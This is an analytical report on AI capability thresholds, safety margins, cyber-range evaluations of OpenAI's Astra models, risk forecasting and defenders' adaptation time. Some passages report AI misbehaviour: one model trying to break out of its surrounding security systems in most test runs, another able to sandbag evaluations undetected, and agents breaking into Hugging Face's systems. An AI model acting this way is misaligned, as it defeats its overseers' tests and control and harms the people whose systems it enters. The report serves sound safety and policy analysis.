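| Complete attacks | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had to take control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research division, starting without login details. The AI Security Institute (2026) concluded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the models had found routes the network's designers never intended. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". A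 twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, one of Windows' protections for login details was switched off, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The Institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the models.

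The lack of internet access probably also held the models back, and a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved their results. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the Institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, but too easy for GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later in September. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. But a better model could not score higher, so the success rate can no longer show improvement.

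The cost of an attack still distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. The older model's median successful attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the newer model's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 attempts with the older model or 59 with the newer one. Under a threshold defined as "can complete Zero Energy", the two models would count as equally dangerous, although the newer one allows more than twice as many attempts for the same money.

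Some outside tests are still hard enough that evaluators can keep using them to track progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. A 39% success rate on hard challenges also doesn't determine whether a model meets a policy's definition.

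The Institute's forecasts went out of date as quickly as its networks did. It also estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend.

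Suppose a developer's next threshold is four times the task length its current model can handle. On the November estimate, a model would reach that threshold in 16 months, but on the February estimate it would take just over nine. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready in time on the first estimate and more than two months late on the second.

### Astra and the missing lead time

With OpenAI's Astra, the threshold worked but the warning came late. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical cyber level. The main steps took less than a month.

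| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Deployed its first model treated as High, the level below Critical |
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out Critical and paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, along with many other Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
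| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI applied its stricter rules on suspicion, 25 days before the final rating. The rating needed human experts because Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark didn't show the limits of its abilities. In the experts' tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also found flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system.

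This evidence fits the definition of Critical fairly well, whereas Anthropic couldn't say the same about Opus 4.6 and its research threshold. There was still some room for interpretation, because one part of the definition requires working attacks on "many" critical systems and OpenAI didn't say how many Astra had broken into. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation. The Institute's results in December supported the rating, particularly under the other part of the definition, which covers new kinds of attack.

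The main weakness was timing, because people inside OpenAI were already working with Astra when the warning came. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. The company extended monitoring to all tool use by Astra only on 7 August, and eleven days later it was still moving many workloads to more secure systems.

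Flood planners on the Thames avoid this by setting an earlier trigger, and OpenAI's High level could have served as one. OpenAI deployed its first High model six months before the warning about Astra and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. Even so, the stricter security for research wasn't ready when it was needed for Astra.

Another obstacle to early warning is that a developer may not be aiming for the ability in question. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute sees cyber skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company that trains a model to program better may therefore also make it better at hacking, and learn by how much only when it runs the tests.

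Unlike a riverside town, a developer can make up for missing lead time by pausing its own work until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI partly did this. Pausing works less well against outsiders, because rival developers and attackers don't have to stop too.

### Decisions that thresholds changed

Despite this record, the Astra release is evidence that thresholds can still constrain AI developers. OpenAI slowed the release because its safety framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, and warned other users that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that this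 might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

OpenAI had taken smaller steps of this kind in June 2025, when it expanded testing and strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology. In 2026, it had new security rules in force within days of its first worrying results, compared with 19 months for the NRC after September 2001. OpenAI could move faster partly because it set the rules, ran the tests and made the changes itself, without needing anyone else's approval.

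But not everything OpenAI did that summer was due to the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's two-week pause in training came after the July incident in which AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave both that incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down more generally, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have done because of the threshold alone.

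The release came two days after the Critical rating. The framework allows this if the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI itself judged that they were, although outside testers had helped look for weaknesses. The Institute's published test confirmed how dangerous the models could be with safeguards off, but provided no evidence about how well the safeguards work.

A capability rating can also fail to reflect what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, with the model's usual safeguards turned off. In 56% of runs, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Astra, which had a higher rating and was the more capable hacker, never tried to.

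However, Astra's improved self-control could make future ratings less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. There is no sign that it did so unprompted during the cyber tests, and deliberate underperformance can't explain a Critical rating. But if a later model hid its abilities unprompted, a low score would no longer be good evidence that it was below the threshold, even on a test hard enough to measure those abilities.

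## How large must a margin be, and how often must a threshold be rechecked?

On the example river, each foot of spare height at a nuclear plant makes up for about 17 years of rising floods. AI developers can convert their safety margins into time in the same way. Those margins usually amount to months, and in that time developers have to both notice a problem and fix it.

### Turning a margin into months

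Suppose a developer tracks some quantity that grows by a factor G each year. It expects harm at a certain level and sets its trigger for stronger safeguards lower, by a factor M. After t years the quantity has grown by G^t, so growth uses up the whole margin when G^t = M, which gives

life of the margin = ln M / ln G years

The quantity may pass the trigger the day after a review, in which case nobody notices for a full review interval, R. The developer then needs the lead time, L, to put the safeguard in place. The margin is large enough if

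ln M / ln G ≥ R + L, or equivalently M ≥ G^(R + L)

The table gives the smallest sufficient margin for several combinations.

| Review interval and lead time | 3-fold growth a year | 9-fold | 81-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month + 3 months | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 months + 3 months | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 months + 6 months | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 6 months + 12 months | 5.2 | 27 | 729 |

For a river whose flood odds grow by 3% a year, a margin of a factor of two in the odds lasts 23 years, so engineers can review it infrequently. If the odds grow 81-fold a year, the same margin lasts less than two months. More frequent reviews help only up to a point, because they shorten the review interval R but not the lead time L. A developer facing 81-fold annual growth with a one-year lead time would need an 81-fold margin even if it tested its models every day.

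### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, included a margin of this kind. Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger a factor of six below the level of concern, measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra compute. It would test a model after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. However fast effective compute grew, it could rise at most fourfold between tests, which left a factor of 1.5 for training that continued during the evaluation.

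Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses 9-fold yearly growth to illustrate ordinary progress and 81-fold to illustrate doubled progress. At those rates, a sixfold buffer would last as follows.

| | 9-fold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Left after a three-month review interval | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Left after a six-month review interval | 3.8 months | None; it ran out about five weeks before the review |

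In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same update that lengthened the interval from three months to six. The bottom row, which combines the buffer with a six-month interval, is therefore hypothetical.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause a model's training and deployment if it triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, so the buffer didn't have to cover the lead time. A pause stops most of the growth in the developer's own model, so the buffer only has to last until the test results are in. This design is sensible for a company that is willing to pause. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

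The 9-fold and 81-fold figures are illustrative and describe scaling rather than risk. Effective computing can also be a poor guide to ability. Version 1.0 proposed tracking it with measures such as loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of the data that Kaplan published in December, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A buffer measured by that loss would have appeared almost unused while the index rose by ten points. Anterola and colleagues put the company's usual pace at about 16 points a year, so measuring the buffer by loss would have missed more than half a year of progress.

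### Why Anthropic gave up the number

To establish a sixfold buffer, a developer has to predict how a model with six times the effective computing would perform before anyone has trained it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its techniques couldn't make such predictions confidently. In one domain, it hadn't explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis. A sudden jump in abilities could use up a margin that should last for months under the formula.

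The longer review interval was meant instead to give teams time for thorough evaluations and better methods, because testing every three months had forced them to put frequency first. Waiting longer also uses up some of the margin, and the formula can estimate how much. At 9-fold growth, three extra months use up a factor of 1.7, so the longer interval improves safety only if the more careful tests correct an underestimate larger than that. At 81-fold growth, the underestimate would have to be larger than a factor of three.

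Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change its results. Under its current policy, the company has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the latest published assessment could be seven months out of date just before the next one comes out. In seven months, effective computing would grow 3.6-fold at the ordinary pace and 13-fold at the doubled pace.

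Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish one. These extra analyses probably do more than scheduled ones to keep assessments current, as long as the company recognises the increase in capability or risk when it happens.

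The company reasonably dropped a number it couldn't support. But a developer that waits for a trigger still relies on some margin, and outsiders need at least a rough figure for that margin to check whether it covers the review interval and the lead time.

### Planning for a fast year

Nobody knows next year's growth rate, and a margin based on the average will be too small whenever growth is faster. Suppose a developer thinks annual growth of 9-fold and 81-fold are equally likely. If it reviews every three months and needs six months to build a safeguard, its margin must last nine months.

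| Growth the developer plans for | Margin | Lasts at 9-fold growth | Lasts at 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 5.2 | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 27-fold, midway between them in ratio | 11.8 | 13.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 81-fold | 27 | 18 months | 9 months |

The middle option has a 50% chance of running out more than two months early. The largest margin is enough in both cases, but if growth is slow, the developer will start work on the safeguard nine months sooner than necessary. That wastes money and may inconvenience users. When the harm could be catastrophic, starting too early is usually better than starting too late, so the developer should plan for a growth rate that it thinks has only a small chance, such as 5%, of being exceeded.

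Recent measurements give good reason to plan for faster capability gains. Anterola and colleagues compared Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, released four and a half months earlier, and found that Anthropic's capability index had risen at 2.66 times its earlier pace. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, a sixfold buffer would have lasted 3.7 months at that pace instead of 9.8. The estimate is rough because it compares only two models, and measuring from Claude Opus 4.6 instead gives a pace 3.29 times the earlier one.

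METR, which had privileged access to Anthropic's evidence, also found an acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. A developer in this position can't treat a doubled pace as a remote possibility.

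Lead times are uncertain too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal from February 2026 to build a better internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The company gave itself until 1 January 2027, about ten and a half months, and had only moderate confidence of succeeding. It finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months. At 9-fold growth, the planned time alone would have used up a factor of 6.7, more than the old buffer, and the actual time would have used up a factor of four. A developer can't count on finishing early when it sets a margin.

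### The gap between tested and achievable ability

A test shows only what the evaluators managed to get out of a model. Someone with better prompts, more attempts or a larger budget may get more, and evaluators call the difference the elicitation gap. Suppose this extra effort makes the model perform like one with e times as much effective computing. The margin then has to cover the gap as well as the growth:

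M ≥ e × G^(R + L)

If e is 2, a sixfold buffer really provides only a factor of three. At 9-fold growth it lasts six months, not 9.8.

Simple techniques can make a large difference to how capable a model appears in an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic ones, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, though it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 89% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily recognise a success.

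Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost could make it so. Even then, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could truly put an upper limit on what a model can do. It later replaced the 1% rule with a requirement that its testing match the effort it expects from attackers. That is a better standard, but it becomes stricter as attackers improve, so an old test result may no longer meet it.

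Models also got further in the simulated cyberattack when they had larger computing budgets, and Anterola and colleagues note that newer models may make better use of extra computing than older ones. If so, tests with a fixed budget would understate both what the newest models can do and how fast capabilities are growing.

Figures for biological weapons show how little margin may be left. In Anthropic's trials, experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well on laboratory protocols as experts without it. For Opus 4.5, about six months later, the figure was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. If that growth had continued, the remaining margin would have lasted about five weeks. But Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. The newer model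 may also have recognised the test and deliberately given less help. With data this noisy, a 1.5% margin provides no real protection, regardless of how long the formula predicts it will last.

### A risk that doubles every seven months

A margin can also refer to the risk itself. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe starts at a rate of 1% a year and doubles every D years. The risk accumulated over t years is

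A = 0.01 × D × (2^(t/D) − 1) / ln 2

and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−A). This is the lifetime risk of the flood wall again, with odds that change continuously. With D at seven months and t at three years, A is 0.289 and the chance is 25%. At a constant 1% a year, it would be 3%.

Nobody has measured a doubling time for catastrophic risk. The table compares a doubling time of seven months with the two that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for the length of cyber tasks models can complete. Task length isn't risk either, but the estimates show how much the margin and the time between checks depend on the doubling time.

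| Doubling time | Chance within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk stays constant | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 8 months | 1.7% | 6.5% | 19% |
| 7 months | 1.9% | 7.9% | 25% |
| 4.7 months | 2.7% | 17% | 68% |

The four cases are hard to tell apart in the first year, and in any of them there would probably be no catastrophe to learn from. A developer that accepted the risk because it was "about 1% a year" could be badly wrong by the third year and have seen no evidence of it.

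In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed, random probability of disaster and argues that developers and societies can change the risk through their choices. The table shows what happens if they don't respond. If the underlying danger doubles every seven months, holding the risk at 1% a year would require each year's new safeguards to cut it to less than a third of what it would be without them.

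### Forecasting rare failures

All of these calculations need a starting estimate, and AI catastrophes have no long record to base one on. It is easier to estimate how often some dangerous model behaviour occurs, because developers can run a model as often as they like. But a company might test a few thousand queries before release, while its users send billions, so a failure too rare to show up in the tests could still happen every day.

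Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, adapted extreme value theory, which flood engineers use, to this problem. A model's answers vary, so they estimated the chance p that each query would produce a given harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. They then converted each p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p)

For the most dangerous queries, the theory often implies a straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a query is. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the larger number of queries expected in use.

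The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p for the worst query by the same fraction. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then ln p has shrunk in size by a third. If the pattern holds, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1.7% chance. The developer would have a warning from 1,000 queries, even though none of them was likely to produce the answer.

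To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues generated queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened across 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes, forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of about 50, although many of those errors involved tiny probabilities. The forecasts for the worst query were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

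They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries. They multiply together each query's chance of producing no harmful answer, just as yearly survival chances are multiplied to get a flood wall's reliability, and subtract the product from one. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 39% chance that at least one will.

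The main assumption is that the queries people send after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. This is another form of stationarity, and attackers have a strong incentive to violate it. In the earlier example, someone who found the query with a 0.2% chance could send it 1,000 times, which gives about an 88% chance of at least one harmful answer. They could also improve the query after each failure. Jones and colleagues didn't test adaptive attackers or new kinds of use. They suggest updating the forecast from live queries, which would help a developer notice gradual changes, but perhaps not an attacker using a new method.

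A developer can therefore learn a good deal from extreme value methods about what happens when ten or a hundred times as many people use a model in familiar ways, but much less about next year's attackers. The methods also forecast harmful answers, which don't necessarily lead to attacks even when they contain dangerous information.

### Expert estimates in a network

Jackson and colleagues' January 2026 white paper on cyber threats recommends using Bayesian networks to represent the steps between a model's answer and the harm. In these networks, each variable, such as a model's ability or the state of defences, has a probability for each of its possible values, and links show how one variable changes the odds of another. When new evidence arrives about one variable, a standard calculation updates the rest.

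In a small network with invented numbers, an attack succeeds 5% of the time if the AI model can't find a certain type of flaw. If the model can find it, the attack succeeds 10% of the time against companies that have installed a fix and 40% of the time against those that haven't.

| What analysts believe | Chance that the model can find the flaw | Companies with the fix | Chance that an attack succeeds |
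|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 50% | 11% |
| After a worrying test result | 80% | 50% | 21% |
| After most companies install the fix | 80% | 90% | 11% |

A capability threshold would depend only on the test result. The network also accounts for the improvement in defences, and analysts can use it to find which input affects the answer most.

When data are scarce, experts supply the probabilities, and analysts can treat each estimate as though it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose experts put a probability at 10% and analysts give that opinion the weight of 20 observations. If 15 of 40 new tests then succeed, the estimate rises to (2 + 15)/(20 + 40), or 28%. If the analysts had given the opinion the weight of 200 observations, the estimate would have risen to only 15%. Overconfident experts can therefore delay a warning, even when the test results are clear.

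Researchers have used such networks for ship collisions and for chain reactions of accidents at chemical plants, where serious events are also rare. For AI, the networks' answers are difficult to check. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data yet exist on when AI risk becomes intolerable, that experts often disagree, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand. They suggest, among other checks, giving a network only the information available before an incident such as the 2025 extortion campaign and seeing whether it predicts the incident. That test would be useful, but a handful of known cases can't show whether a forecast of 1% should have been 3%.

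Jones and colleagues can check their forecasts against tens of thousands of queries, but only for behaviour that a developer can test. A network can include attackers and defences, but it relies on judgements that are much harder to check. A developer could combine the two methods by using the extreme value forecast as one input to the network.

Neither removes the need for regular rechecks. Analysts have to keep adding new evidence to a network and review its variables and links, in case attackers have found a route that it leaves out.

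## What limits the harm once a threshold has been passed?

A developer can recheck its thresholds on schedule and still release a dangerous model, or a less careful rival may release one. Nuclear operators prepare for the equivalent failure with FLEX, a set of portable pumps and generators for floods worse than the plant was designed to withstand. In AI, much of this backup protection depends on groups outside the company, such as software maintainers, hospitals, DNA suppliers and emergency services. The time they have to prepare depends on how quickly a dangerous ability spreads from the leading models to ones that anyone can run.

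### Adapting to models that already exist

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Refusals, access limits and capability thresholds act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the later ones, and takes as given which models exist and who has them. Climate policy similarly distinguishes mitigation, which cuts emissions, from adaptation, which prepares for the warming that happens anyway.

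Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can reduce each factor in the formula N × P × h from the first section. Hiding staff contact details can make the attack harder to attempt, which lowers the number of attempts (N). Training staff and limiting who may open sensitive files can lower the chance of success (P). Planting false documents on the company's servers can make stolen files less useful, which lowers the harm per success (h).

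Lowering h can take surprisingly few resources. In July 2026, an attack disrupted a pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,800 people. City workers isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in around 90 minutes (Noyes, 2026, *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*), and they didn't need to know how capable the attacker's tools were to do so.

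### The adaptation buffer

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability appears in the leading models and when it becomes cheap and widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, which is also why compute thresholds drift. Toner estimates that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A government that wanted to prevent everyone from having a fixed ability would therefore have to watch more and more people. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, and even those controls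 took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

For planning purposes, the buffer matters only in comparison with the defence:

spare time = buffer − time the defence needs

If the buffer is shorter than the time defenders need, attackers have the ability before the defence is ready. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide availability and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. A forecast six months before a model appears gives defenders as much extra time as a six-month delay in its spread and inconveniences fewer users.

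### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it. Its release therefore ends the buffer for skilled attackers, though people without the hardware or money to run it may have to wait longer. Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

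Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Epoch AI used broad indexes of ability to estimate how far open-weight models are behind the frontier, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete. Estimates for cyber skills come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a Lyptus Research study that The Decoder reported.

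| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Broad index, best open-weight model | 2 months at its release in November, 3 by 3 December |
| Raschka | Broad index, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Broad index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | Nearly 7 months |
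| Barry | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |

Both of the Institute's rows are for the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The Institute can't tell whether the model stopped there because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. It treats the longer lag on the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

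It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The Institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in its 2026 tests, but Barry's estimate from October 2026 is no shorter than the Institute's. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few months of data can't support that extrapolation.

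All of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. The developer may have had the ability privately before then, but that extra time helps outside defenders only if the developer shares the model or warns them. The lag also changes with every release, so an average can mislead. Defenders should plan for the shortest plausible lag, just as developers should plan their margins for a year of fast progress.

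### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can gain time by giving a new model to defenders first. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users more capable and less restricted models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. TechInformed reported plans to extend the programme to federal, state and local government and to smaller infrastructure providers. OpenAI was still widening access for trusted defenders with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a November model for finding and fixing security flaws.

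How much time defenders gain from early access to a model depends on whether open-weight developers learn from the public version. Suppose defenders get the model two months before the public, and an open-weight equivalent normally follows five months after public release. If open-weight developers depend on the public model, for example by training on its answers, defenders have seven months before the equivalent arrives instead of five. If those developers were making the same progress independently, holding the model back wouldn't delay them, but defenders would still get two months in which attackers couldn't try to get round the closed model's safeguards.

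Staged access also leaves people out. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points can be true, because an open model is valuable to a company with engineers ready to use it but does little for a hospital without them.

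OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give cyber defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control, and to help pay for repairs that organisations have put off for decades. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the tools it recommends, but CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reaches a similar one. It urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, with the government helping to decide which flaws to fix first.

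### A cyber example

In 2026, the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on 21 October, a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies had spent two months dealing with that flaw and a related one. OpenAI released Sol in July, so if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with similar cyber ability would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. On that estimate, the repair was ready between a few weeks and about four months before such a model would appear.

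But a website stays exposed until its owner installs the repair. If half of the unprotected sites install it each month, 50% are still exposed after one month and about 6% after four. A one-month lag would therefore leave eight times as many sites exposed as a four-month lag.

Publishing a repair also helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new is easier than finding the flaw themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 used this method on Firefox. Working from fixes that were public but had not reached users, it built one-click attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian defence doctrine (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and in some cases to hours.

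The buffer of several months therefore protects mainly against flaws that nobody has announced. After an announcement, defenders may have only days, no matter how far behind open-weight models are. For this reason, the PHP coalition prepared protections before it disclosed the flaws. Software companies can also deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which would help users who never read security notices.

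### A biological example

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may need to order DNA, and suppliers can check both the sequence and the customer. Toner lists this screening among the measures worth expanding. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US government to set screening standards. The resulting framework appeared in April 2024 and was due to apply to federally funded buyers about 18 months after the order. A new administration ordered a rewrite of the framework in May 2025.

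Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for biological abilities, and the Institute warns against applying its cyber figures to other fields. If biology followed the general average of four months, an 18-month programme that started when the ability first appeared would leave 14 months of exposure. To avoid that, officials would have to start 14 months before the first capable model appeared. A nine-month emergency programme would cut the exposure to five months.

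Screening DNA orders is useful even if it starts after the threshold has been passed, because someone who has downloaded a model still has to obtain the DNA. But an attacker may look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so protection depends on how many suppliers take part.

Researchers can't finish a vaccine until they know which virus they are fighting. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Until a vaccine is ready, stockpiled masks and early detection have to limit the harm. Governments can prepare these without knowing the virus or the AI model that helped to make it, so preparing them is a better use of a short buffer than waiting for a precise forecast.

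### Reporting and recovery

Defenders can't react to an attack they haven't heard about, but Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. They also found gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents and cross-border exercises. They recommend quick containment for harms that spread fast, and safeguards before release for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

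An emergency plan might first protect the services that must never fail. Estonia has faced attacks from a much larger adversary since 2007, and Raieste and colleagues want its government to decide which services those are and protect them, so that a successful attack elsewhere doesn't become decisive. They don't aim to make the country invulnerable. The approach resembles the "hardened core" at French nuclear plants.

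Such plans need money and staff. *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026) reported that US state officials lacked the funding, personnel and training to protect water, energy and healthcare. *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (Axios, 2026) describes a $1 billion commitment by OpenAI that includes subsidised access to its models for organisations like these. The commitment should help, but using AI to find more flaws won't make a water utility safer if it has no one to fix them.

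### When there is no buffer

A measured lag gives no protection if thieves steal a leading model's weights or a developer publishes them on the first day. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Attackers would then not have to wait for a new release, and defenders might learn of the technique from the first attack.

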